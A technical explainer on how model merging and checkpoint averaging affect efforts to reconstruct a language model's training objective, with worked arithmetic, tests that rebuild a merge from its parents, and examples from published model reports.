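# How to account for model merging and checkpoint averaging when reconstructing a language model's training objective

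## Why averaged weights complicate the review of a training objective

Model merging computes the weights of a new neural network directly from the weights of two or more existing ones, without further training. Developers of language models use it to combine specialised models into one, and to steady the result of a single training run by averaging checkpoints from its last stretch. It requires little more computation than addition. It also makes it harder to reconstruct what the developers trained a model to do, because every training stage optimises a stated quantity and a merge does not.

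### From stage losses to a composite objective

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Training changes them in small steps. Each step lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples, or raises a reward, which measures how well it did. From time to time, the training software saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

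Most language models go through three stages. In pre-training the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss and swaps the text for example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and something else scores them, either a second network trained on human preferences (a reward model) or a program that checks the result. The quantity to raise is usually

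expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here the policy is the model in training, and the reference is often the same model at the start of the stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference's, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

A reviewer who has these pieces can write them down together as a composite objective:

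J(θ) = μ₁L₁(θ) + μ₂L₂(θ) + … − μ_R R(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, each L is a loss, R is the reward with its KL penalty, and each μ is an objective weight, the share that one term receives. No optimiser ever lowered this sum as a whole. The stages ran one after another, and the later ones partly overwrote the earlier ones, so the sum is a description and the μ's are estimates. It is still worth having, because a reviewer can hold it against the model's behaviour. If a model flatters its users and the objective contains a large term for user approval, the flattery is what one would expect. If there is no such term, it needs another explanation.

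Merging complicates this comparison. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned copies of the Qwen 3.5 language models separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety, then merged the five "experts" using several recipes. In one setting, they merged four-billion-parameter experts trained well past their best validation loss. A plain average of these experts refused 17% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Merging the same experts with TIES, a recipe that discards small weight changes and those that go against the prevailing direction, produced a model that refused 68.5%. Both merged models come from the same training losses, so a composite objective that lists only those losses would be the same for both.

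### The banking practice behind this kind of review

Reconstructing a model's objective from the record of its development is a task borrowed from bank model validation, where it is part of the review of conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes that review as assessing and documenting a model's design, construction and developmental testing, where design includes the key choices, assumptions, judgments and selection of data. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with the two other federal bank regulators on 17 April 2026, as letter SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7 of 2011, which is now withdrawn. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. A separate framework for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), covers those systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),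 which supervises national banks, published it in November, and its title is the federal government's current term for AI. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new supervisory expectations. Reviewers of language models can therefore borrow banking's method, but neither document requires anyone to account for a merge.

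### What a merge is

In its basic form a merge is a weighted sum:

θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₖθₖ

The θ's on the right are the parents and the λ's are the merge coefficients. In a plain average of k parents, every λ is 1/k. The parents need the same architecture because the sum is taken position by position. Some recipes depart from this form. TIES, for example, in effect gives a parent coefficients that vary by position and are sometimes zero.

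The oldest kind of weight averaging in common use combines checkpoints from a single training run. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the present literature back to stochastic weight averaging, a 2018 method of this kind. Its inventors found that the average of several late checkpoints tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss and perform better on new data.

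A model soup averages the weights from several fine-tuning runs, whereas the usual practice had been to keep the best run and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model 72 times from one pre-trained starting point, with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings. The best single run reached 80.38% accuracy on the ImageNet test, and the average of all 72 reached 79.97%. On five variants of the test with unfamiliar kinds of images, the average scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single run. A "greedy" soup, which adds runs one at a time and keeps only those that do not lower accuracy on held-out data, reached 81.03% on ImageNet.

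Task arithmetic works with differences. A task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is what fine-tuning changed in the starting model θ₀, and the merge adds several of these back with a scaling factor:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₖ)

Collecting terms shows that this is still a weighted sum, in which the starting model is a parent with coefficient 1 − kλ. With two task vectors and λ = 1, the result is θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀, so the starting model's coefficient is −1. This is not an ordinary average, because the result can lie well outside the region between the parents, but it can still work. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models, some with overlapping or conflicting aims. Of the six methods they tested, only task arithmetic reliably beat the starting model, generally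 by less than one per cent.

Developers also merge the policies and reward models used in reinforcement learning. An average of policies is a policy, so the reviewer can treat it like any other merged model. An average of reward models needs separate treatment because a later stage trains a model to increase the score it produces. The merged reward model is then part of the composite objective, within the term R.

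### Why averages usually work, and when they fail

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks does not necessarily produce a good one. The loss is a highly irregular function of the weights, so it could be higher at the midpoint than at either end. When it isn't, the usual explanation is linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays about as low along the straight line between the two models as it is at the ends.

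In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when this holds. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end on the same data in a different random order. They measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies' weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends, and counted the copies as connected if it was under two percentage points. When the copies split at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. When the copies split after 3% of training for one standard network (ResNet-20), or after 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50), the barrier was gone. Copies that split later also train separately for less time, which might have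 explained the result, so they reran the test on two of the networks with full-length training after the split and found no difference.

Those were image classifiers whose copies differed only in random noise. Compared with them, fine-tuned language models have the advantage that their parents share all of pre-training, and the disadvantage that the parents often learn from different data. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that the shared pre-training helps, but adds that this does not show that arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints will merge safely.

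Barriers from different papers are not always comparable. Song and Zheng subtract the worse endpoint's loss from the highest loss on the line between the two models, while Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoints' losses. If the endpoints have losses of 1.0 and 2.0 and the loss along the line never exceeds 2.0, the barrier is 0 by Song and Zheng's formula and 0.5 by Frankle and colleagues' formula. The difference matters most when the parent models have different specialities, because one parent will usually do much worse than the other on any given task.

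Averaging models that don't share a starting checkpoint fails even when the models are good, because the units inside a layer have no fixed order and two networks can compute the same function with their units shuffled. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute x as relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit has input and output weights of 1, and the other has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint mostly avoids this, because each unit keeps the role that pre-training gave it.

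*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) measured how much plain interpolation between independently trained language models raises the loss. For Pythia, a family of open research models, the increase was 9.9 at 14 million parameters and 4.6 at one billion. For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. After Li and Shen transformed both parents so that their internal parts corresponded, the increases fell to 0.86 and 0.23, although the increase remained markedly higher for a seven-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo. A reviewer who finds this kind of alignment in a pipeline should record it as a training step because, although it leaves each parent's outputs unchanged, it finds the transformations by gradient descent on a stated loss, that of the interpolated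 models.

A low barrier between two models makes it likely that merging them will produce a working language model, but it doesn't show how much of each parent's training has survived. In the Qwen experiments, the barrier between pairs of experts grew with the length of fine-tuning and was still below 0.35 at five times the best length, which Kozodoi and colleagues call moderate. Over the same range, the plain average of all five experts lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. Even at its best, that average refused only about a quarter of the harmful requests.

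### What "no loss describes it" means

Saying that no loss describes a merge means that the developers did not get the merged weights by minimizing a loss function, though the weights may still be at the minimum of one.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and parent A minimises the loss θ², which puts it at 0, while parent B minimises (θ − 4)², which puts it at 4. Their average, 2, minimises ½θ² + ½(θ − 4)². Nobody trained on that sum, but doing so would have led to the same weight, so the sum is the implied objective of the merge. The objective weights μ equal the merge coefficients λ here only because the two losses have the same curvature. Something similar can hold for task arithmetic. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient, so adding several resembles a step of joint training, though that step may stop well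 short of the joint minimum.

Any weights θ* minimise the function ‖θ − θ*‖², so the claim that a merged model minimises some loss is always true and therefore uninformative. The claim needs two restrictions to be useful. First, the candidate losses must be sums, with positive coefficients μ, of the losses and rewards that the pipeline actually used. Second, "minimise" must mean getting about as close to the minimum as ordinary training would have, since the parent models are not exactly at their own minima either.

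With those restrictions, a reviewer can reach one of three verdicts on a merge.

1. The objective is unchanged. The parents all lowered the same loss, and the merge is another approximate solution to the same problem. An average of late checkpoints from one run is the usual candidate. A soup needs a closer look, because the 72 runs of Wortsman and colleagues also varied label smoothing, a setting that alters the loss itself.

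2. The objective has changed to a weighted objective that the reviewer can write down. The parents lowered different losses, and the merged weights lie at or near the minimum of some weighted sum of them, as in the one-weight example.

3. No such weighted objective exists. This is certain when the merged model is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other model is at least as good on every loss and better on one. Whatever positive μ's the reviewer tries, the other model has the lower sum. The averaged network that always outputs 0 is a case of this, since both its parents do better on the only task there is. One dominating model is enough to establish the verdict, but failing to find one does not rule it out.

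## Listing the merges in a pipeline and checking them against the weights

Merges are easy to miss. A merge takes minutes, may get half a sentence in a technical report, and produces a file that looks like any other checkpoint, whereas a training stage leaves a dataset, a loss log and a large computing bill. The review therefore starts with an inventory containing one record per merge. Where the parent checkpoints still exist, the reviewer can then check the records against the weights.

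### The record for one merge

The record lists the parent models, the data and loss used to train each one, their common ancestor, the merge formula, its coefficients, the tensors left out of the merge, who chose the coefficients and by what score, and any training that followed. A tensor is one block of weights, such as a matrix in one layer.

The quickest source for several of these is the merge's configuration file. Many developers use mergekit, an open-source tool. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the user writes a short plain-text configuration file, and mergekit loads the parents, matches their tensors by name and applies the chosen method. The file lists the parents, the formula and the coefficients. It contains no information about how the parents were trained or why those coefficients were chosen.

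For example, KBTG Labs, part of the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, merged models to get one eight-billion-parameter model that could handle both finance and the Thai language. Most of the record of this merge comes from the lab's technical report, *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026).

| Entry | Three-parent merge by KBTG Labs |
|---|---|
| Parents | Qwen3-8B, ThaiLLM-8B, THaLLE-Finance-8B |
| Data and loss behind each | Qwen3-8B: several stages of instruction and safety training. ThaiLLM-8B: next-token prediction on 63 billion tokens of Thai text. THaLLE-Finance-8B: several rounds of supervised fine-tuning on finance |
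| Common ancestor | Qwen3-8B-Base; the finance model descends from it by way of Qwen3-8B |
| Formula | Weighted average |
| Coefficients | 1/3 each |
| Tensors left out | To be settled from the mergekit recipe |
| Who chose, and by what score | The developers, who set equal weights and describe no search |
| Training that followed | None |

The entry for the ancestor matters more than it seems to. Write q for everything that instruction tuning added to Qwen3-8B-Base, t for what the Thai text added, and f for what the finance data added on top of q. The three parents are then base + q, base + t and base + q + f, and their average is

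θ_merged = base + ⅔q + ⅓t + ⅓f

Three equal coefficients therefore give instruction tuning twice the share of either speciality. KBTG Labs can describe this part of the training least because another company did it. The report's table lists Qwen3-8B's training technique as "Multiples", so a reviewer would have to look in that company's documentation to find the losses used.

A merge may cover only part of the network, so the list needs an entry for the tensors it leaves out. *LLMTailor* reports that mergekit leaves out the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) and the prediction head, at least when it recombines models layer by layer. Tensors like these come whole from one parent, so that parent's coefficient for them is 1, whatever the recipe gives for the other tensors.

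The record should include how the merge coefficients were chosen, because choosing them can be a small optimisation of its own. A development log in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where the developer was apparently the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists three merges scored on 50 validation tasks. Two models merged at 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 tasks, an equal average of three checkpoints solved 10, and the same two models at 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. The developer kept the first. The fall from 12 to 5 after a shift of 0.05 suggests that much of the score was noise, which a record of only the winning coefficients would not show. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve 10 tasks on average and typically land about three above or below that.

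*Trajectory Soup* (2026), which averages checkpoints from several branches of training, recommends recording the full grid of settings tried, the tie-breaking rule and the data held out for selection. The method also selects the parent checkpoints. Within a branch, it averages those with the highest selection scores, which need not be the latest. "Uniform average of 12 checkpoints" would describe such a merge accurately but omit that test results were used to choose the checkpoints.

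### What developers disclose

Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its training data and code, is fairly open about merging. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two merges in Ai2's 32-billion-parameter base model. The first came after mid-training, a stage of further pre-training on a smaller, better dataset. Ai2 ran this stage twice with different random seeds and merged the results. The merged model scored 69.7 on Ai2's group of mathematics tests, while the separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4. The second merge came after the stage that taught the model to handle long documents, when Ai2 averaged the checkpoints from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921. Ai2 ran mid-training only once for the seven-billion-parameter model, because early experiments at that size showed no similar gain from merging. Models of different sizes in the same release can therefore need different lists of merges.

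Ai2 merged again when it trained the base model to reason before answering. The fine-tuned checkpoint was a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates. The passage that reports this mentions mergekit but doesn't give the merge weights, so a reviewer would look for them in the training appendix or ask for the recipe.

Even open documentation can leave it unclear how a merge's parents were trained. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes merging two mid-training runs on different 100-billion-token subsets of the data, "as for Olmo 3 32B". The passage in *Olmo 3* mentions only the seeds. Its results table counts 5.5 trillion training tokens before mid-training, 5.6 trillion for each run and 5.7 trillion for the merge. Those counts fit two separate subsets, but they would also fit one subset that Ai2 counted twice. The difference hardly matters if both subsets are random samples of one mixture,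 because the parents were then trained to lower the same loss either way, but subsets that differ in composition would give the parents different losses.

NVIDIA reports choosing its merges by comparing candidates. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes merging checkpoints over three window lengths at each point of pre-training and keeping the best merge. The base model it used for later training was a merge over 500 billion tokens. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA chose the final checkpoint from "a large set of checkpoint merges" that varied in how many tokens the model had seen, in window length (125 billion to one trillion tokens) and in ordering (sequential, random or reversed). The chosen merge also had a 500-billion-token window. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for the merges it used during training. If the final merge used the same spacing, it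 combined about 20 parent checkpoints.

These details still do not determine the coefficients. NVIDIA weighted the merges it made during training to imitate a falling learning rate, but it does not state which ordering the chosen merge used, and the ordering presumably decides which checkpoint gets which coefficient. The selection rule is also imprecise, because NVIDIA preferred this merge for its "balanced trade-off between knowledge, math, and code" but gives no formula for the balance.

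*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a simpler merge in more detail. Its developers averaged two experts, Marathon and Sprint, with equal weight. They report that the merged model beat both experts on two tests, scored between them on a third and scored slightly below the better one on a fourth. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also lists the merges that its developers tried but did not adopt.

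Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention merging, but it describes both pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) names improved versions of WARM, which averages reward models, and WARP, which averages policies, and it mentions learning from weight-averaged reward models. "Similar" doesn't establish whether Google kept these steps for Gemma 4, so neither "none" nor a copy of Gemma 3's entry would be justified. The right entry for Gemma 4 is "not disclosed; the developer reported merging for the previous version".

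### Rebuilding the merge from its parents

With the merged model, the parents and their ancestor in hand, a reviewer can test the record by arithmetic. For each tensor, subtract the ancestor's weights from those of every parent and of the merged model. Call the differences Δ₁ to Δₖ for the parents and Δ_merged for the merge. If the merge was a weighted average or a sum of task vectors, then

Δ_merged = λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₖΔₖ

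Least squares finds the λ's that minimize the sum of squared differences between the left and right sides. The residual is the part of Δ_merged that the fit does not reproduce. The number to report is the residual's length divided by the length of Δ_merged.

Suppose fine-tuning changed a three-weight tensor by (1, 0, 2) in parent A and by (0, 1, 1) in parent B, and the merged model's tensor differs from the ancestor's by (0.25, 0.75, 1.25). The first weight moved only in A, so A's coefficient is 0.25, and the second moved only in B, so B's is 0.75. With these coefficients, the third weight should differ by 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, which it does, so there is no residual and the weights match the record.

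Now suppose that the third entry is 1.10. No pair of coefficients fits all three entries any more. Least squares requires the residual to be at right angles to each parent's change, which gives two equations:

5λ_A + 2λ_B = 2.45

2λ_A + 2λ_B = 1.85

The solution is λ_A = 0.20 and λ_B = 0.725. These coefficients give (0.20, 0.725, 1.125), which leaves a residual of (0.05, 0.025, −0.025), about 4.5% of the merged change. Something besides a weighted average changed this tensor, either a merge recipe that trims some of the changes or later training.

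Only one entry in the example was wrong, but least squares spread the error over all three and moved both coefficients. When the developer has declared the coefficients, the reviewer should therefore test those first. Subtracting 0.25 of A's change and 0.75 of B's leaves (0, 0, −0.15), which confines the discrepancy to the third entry. This test also helps distinguish trimming from later training. If a recipe had trimmed B's change at that position without changing the coefficients, the entry would be 0.50. Trimming A's would give 0.75, and trimming both would give 0. The actual value is 1.10, so later training is the better explanation.

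The test is much stronger on a real tensor than it looks here. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, and only two coefficients are available to fit them all. Two unrelated parents would account for, on average, about two parts in 17 million of the matrix's squared length, so a residual near zero almost certainly means that the merged tensor came from those parents or from models that carry the same changes.

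The fit should run separately on each tensor to reveal any that were left out of the merge, which will have a coefficient of 1 for one parent and 0 for the others. When the coefficients sum to one, any choice of ancestor gives the same answer. In task arithmetic, however, the ancestor has its own coefficient, so subtracting the wrong model leaves a residual even if everything else in the record is right.

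### When an honest record fails the test, or a vague one passes

Some residual comes from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, which can shift a weight by up to 0.4% of its size. Fine-tuning may have moved the same weight by only 1%, so rounding could account for two fifths of the change. An investigator can test for this by repeating the declared merge at the declared precision, rounding the result in the same way and comparing the files. An exact match shows that rounding explains the whole residual. If the precision is unknown, comparing the repeated merge before and after rounding shows how large a residual to expect from rounding alone.

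Differences in storage layout can cause a bigger failure. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, two checkpoints may hold equivalent tensors in different layouts. *Occamy-1.0* reports this problem with the two parents of its merge. The developers converted both to a common layout, checked that the tensors corresponded, added them at 32-bit precision and verified the written files independently. A reviewer who skipped the conversion would compare unrelated weights and find a large residual, even though the developers had declared the merge correctly.

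The opposite failure is a perfect fit with meaningless coefficients. Suppose B's change from the reference is exactly twice A's. Any merge of the two then has many equally good descriptions, since 0.5 of A and 0.25 of B give the same weights as 1.0 of A and none of B. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run come close to this, because they share most of their change from a distant ancestor. Using the earliest checkpoint in the window as the reference removes some of the overlap. A reviewer should also refit after adding a little noise to the weights. If the coefficients change a lot but the residual barely changes, the test has confirmed which models were merged but not in what proportions.

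SLERP, which follows an arc between two parents, passes the test with unusual coefficients. In its usual form it computes

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors and t runs from 0 to 1. This is still a weighted sum, but the coefficients add up to more than one. Halfway between two vectors at right angles, each is 0.71 instead of 0.5. They also vary from tensor to tensor if the tool measures the angle for each tensor separately. When the developer applied SLERP to whole weights and the reviewer fits changes, the excess over one appears as a small residual in the direction of the ancestor's weights. Adding those weights to the fit, as if they were another parent, removes it. For two fine-tuned versions of one model, the excess may be too small to matter: at an angle of two degrees, the halfway coefficients add up to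 1.00015.

Sparsified merges such as TIES fail the test but leave a recognisable pattern. If the recipe kept only the largest tenth of each parent's changes, the merged weight exactly equals the ancestor's wherever the recipe discarded every parent's change, and many exact matches are hard to explain any other way. The fitted coefficients are misleading for these merges. If a parent's changes follow a bell curve, the largest tenth carries about 44% of their squared length, so least squares would return roughly 0.44 of the true coefficient even with no conflict between parents. Running the declared recipe on the parents and comparing the output with the merged model is a better test. If nobody declared a recipe, the reviewer can fit only the positions where the merged weight differs from the ancestor's and look for groups of positions that share the same coefficients.

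Later training distorts the estimated coefficients most, because it adds its own change to the merged weights. A change at right angles to everything the parents had learned would leave the coefficients intact and increase only the residual. But later stages often use related data, so part of the new change looks like a larger or smaller contribution from one of the parents. In the three-weight example, shifting one entry by 0.15 lowered A's coefficient by a fifth.

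For this reason the check works best on the checkpoint the merge produced, before any further training. The released checkpoint can be several training stages later. NVIDIA, for example, followed the merge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with 33 billion tokens of training on long documents, then supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from more than ten specialised teachers. The released checkpoints do not include the merge's parents, so only NVIDIA could run the check. An outsider has a better chance with *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose developers released 380 checkpoints and their merging code. A reviewer inside the company should ask for the merged checkpoint and its parents early, before someone deletes them to save space.

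### What the weights reveal without the parents

If the parent models are no longer available, a reviewer can still compare the model with a suspected ancestor. Fine-tuning keeps the hidden units in the same positions, and Song and Zheng add that models from one checkpoint stay comparatively close together. A close position-by-position match is therefore strong evidence of common descent, but a poor match is weaker evidence against it, since somebody may have shuffled the units. The threshold for a close match depends on the architecture and the amount of training, so the reviewer should first make the same comparison on models whose descent is known.

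With only the finished weights, a reviewer can support a claim about where a model came from, but has to rely on the developer to know whether a merge took place. Any set of weights is the average of infinitely many pairs of others, and nothing in the file marks it as the product of a merge. Hints of a merge have other explanations too. For example, a merged model may lie closer to its ancestor than a reviewer would expect, because the average of two unrelated changes of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either. Fewer training steps or a lower learning rate would have the same effect.

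The model's weights also hold some information about the training data, which can help reconstruct the objective. If a developer fine-tuned a model on 30% code and 70% mathematics with the same loss throughout, the stage minimised 0.3L_code + 0.7L_maths. Recovering the data mixture therefore gives the coefficients of the objective for that stage.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to estimate how much of each kind of data a model was fine-tuned on. The method is unrelated to the policy averaging of the same name that Google used for Gemma 3. It needs the fine-tuned model, its base model and labelled samples from each kind of data. It interpolates between the two models to create 15 stand-ins for the missing training checkpoints. At each stand-in, it measures how far a training step on each sample would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model. Samples of the kinds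 of data that made up much of the training set should move them further. A small neural network, trained on other models with known mixtures, then converts the average movement for each kind into an estimated share.

The tests used two small, old language models, BERT-base and GPT-2-small, with a little over 100 million parameters each. For each of four text collections, Huang and colleagues drew 40 random mixtures, fine-tuned a copy of each model on 5,000 examples from each mixture, and compared the estimated shares with the true ones. The best version of the method had a mean absolute error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, or about 5 and 10 percentage points per share. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 0.154. The main alternative, membership inference, uses the drop in an example's loss to infer whether the example was in the training set, and had errors of 0.063 and 0.141.

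These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. The paper's text reports improvements of 35% and 30% over the best rival, but the figures in its results table give 27% and 26%. Membership inference was more accurate for both models on the collection with ten kinds of data, the most in the study. On that collection, the new method's error for GPT-2 was 0.063, barely better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. A simpler version that needs no models with known mixtures did worse than membership inference on BERT (0.086) and slightly better on GPT-2 (0.127). The "kinds of data" were also narrower than the ones a reviewer cares about, since they were classes within one collection, such as the topics of news stories.

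Using the method on a merged language model would go well beyond this evidence. Every model in the experiments came from a single fine-tuning run, and the paper leaves open whether interpolation still works for models that went through several stages with different objectives. The accurate version also requires many fine-tuned models. Its small network learned from 32 of them for each collection, and a reviewer would have to produce something similar at full size. If the reviewer applied the method to an average of a code expert and a mathematics expert, it would return shares for code and mathematics as if someone had trained on the mixture. The estimate could suggest which losses to consider, but it could not show that the merged weights come close to minimising the sum of those losses.

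## Accounting for averages of checkpoints from one training run

An average of checkpoints from a single run is usually the easiest merge to account for, because the same process, lowering the same loss, produced all of them. Averaging changes how much each part of the run counts in the final weights, much as a different learning rate (the setting that scales the size of each training step) would, but it doesn't change the loss. The objective is therefore usually unchanged, unless the data or the reward changed between the first and last checkpoints in the average.

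### How an average reweights the updates

Call the weights just before the averaged stretch θ₀, and let u₁ be everything that training adds to them before the software saves the next checkpoint, θ₁. Each later checkpoint contains all the updates so far:

θ₁ = θ₀ + u₁

θ₂ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂

θ₃ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

θ₄ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄

All four checkpoints contain u₁, three contain u₂, two contain u₃ and only the last contains u₄. Their plain average is therefore

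θ_avg = θ₀ + u₁ + 0.75u₂ + 0.5u₃ + 0.25u₄

Lowering the learning rate to 75%, 50% and 25% of its value over the last three intervals would shrink the updates in the same proportions.

*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that an update's weight in the average is the sum of the coefficients of all the checkpoints that contain it. Conversely, a checkpoint's coefficient is the drop in weight from the update just before it to the update just after it. Developers can therefore choose a decay curve and calculate the average that imitates it, as long as the curve never rises.

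The rule also covers exponential moving averages, which keep a share 1 − α of the old average each time and add a share α of the newest weights. In an average that has been running for a long time, the mth update from the end has weight 1 − (1 − α)^m. If the average takes in every training step with α = 0.001, a step 1,000 from the end has weight 0.63 and a step 3,000 from the end has weight 0.95, so the imitated decay takes up only the last few thousand steps. (A moving average that serves as the reference in a KL penalty is another matter, since it changes the objective.)

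Over a short window, the result depends on how the average starts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, give two formulas for the exponential average. One starts from the first checkpoint and updates from there. The other assigns each checkpoint a coefficient directly, and those coefficients add up to one only after rescaling. With four checkpoints and α = 0.2, the two differ a good deal:

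| Average of four checkpoints | Coefficients, earliest first | Weights of u₁ to u₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Linearly rising | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Exponential, starting from the first checkpoint | 0.51, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20 | 1, 0.49, 0.36, 0.20 |
| Exponential, rescaled | 0.17, 0.22, 0.27, 0.34 | 1, 0.83, 0.61, 0.34 |
| Imitating a 1 − √t decay | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 1, 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 |

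So the record needs the coefficients as well as the name of the scheme. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model from the Korean company SK Telecom, says that the last six checkpoints of pre-training were averaged with a "1 − √" weighting that favours the more recent ones. But an average that imitates a 1 − √t decay favours the earlier ones. By the rule above, its six coefficients would be about 0.41, 0.17, 0.13, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, earliest first. The last update would then have a weight of 0.09, or 0.41 if SK Telecom used the same numbers in reverse order. A reviewer would need the merge script to tell which weighting was used.

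### Why the match with a falling learning rate is approximate

The sums above are exact, but the comparison with a lower learning rate is approximate, because training computed every update at the unaveraged weights. If the learning rate had fallen, the smaller steps would have led to different weights and therefore to different later updates.

For example, a model with one weight, θ, and the loss ½θ² might start at θ = 1 with a constant learning rate of 1.9. Each step subtracts 1.9 times the current weight and overshoots the minimum at 0. The first four checkpoints are −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 and 0.656, and their average is −0.041. If the learning rate had instead fallen to 75%, 50% and 25% of its initial value over the last three steps, the weight would have ended at 0.010. The average and the decayed run's final weight are on opposite sides of the minimum, but both are far closer to it than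 the original run's last checkpoint.

The derivation by Tian and colleagues also leaves out the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. And since developers save checkpoints only at intervals, the imitated decay falls in steps instead of smoothly. The steps seem to do little harm. Over a window of 80 billion tokens, Tian and colleagues got an average benchmark score of 62.8 from two checkpoints, 63.4 from four, 63.8 from eight and 63.6 from sixteen.

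### Evidence that averaging and decay do the same job

If averaging checkpoints can substitute for learning rate decay, a run with a constant learning rate and averaging should perform about as well as a run with decay, and using both should be only slightly better than using either alone.

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance tested the first prediction on a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. After 1.4 trillion tokens, they split the run into two branches and trained each on another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one at a decaying rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints performed much better than the decaying branch at first, when its learning rate had not yet fallen much, and about as well later. In other constant-rate runs, averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model of the same size and from 54.3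 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion parameters.

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, ran a similar comparison with a 16-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data, one at a constant rate and one with decay. In the constant-rate branch, the best plain average of checkpoints scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, and the best average weighted to imitate a 1 − √t decay scored 64.06. The best checkpoint from the decayed branch scored 62.67. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the merged model scored 64.07 and the decayed one 62.90. Selection may explain part of the merged model's lead, because the team used these same benchmarks to choose the best result in each branch. The paper also reports inconsistent gains on individual tests across its abstract, text and tables,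 so the overall averages are safer to use.

The same group combined the two methods and found that neither averaging checkpoints from within a decay nor starting a decay from an averaged model improved on the decay alone. This result is more informative for a reviewer because, if averaging moved the weights towards a different objective, it should still have had an effect after a decay.

In *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit is left. They averaged 15 checkpoints, saved 4 billion tokens apart, at three points in the training of a two-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

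| Tokens seen | Constant rate, last checkpoint | Constant rate, averaged | Decayed, last checkpoint | Decayed, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629 billion | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342 billion | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306 billion | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging checkpoints gained 1.6 to 1.7 points when the learning rate was constant and 0.1 to 0.4 points after it had decayed. Averaging at a constant rate matched the decay exactly at 629 billion tokens but was 0.7 points behind at 2,306 billion. Better data may explain part of that gap, because the developers generally shift the mixture towards higher-quality sources while the learning rate falls.

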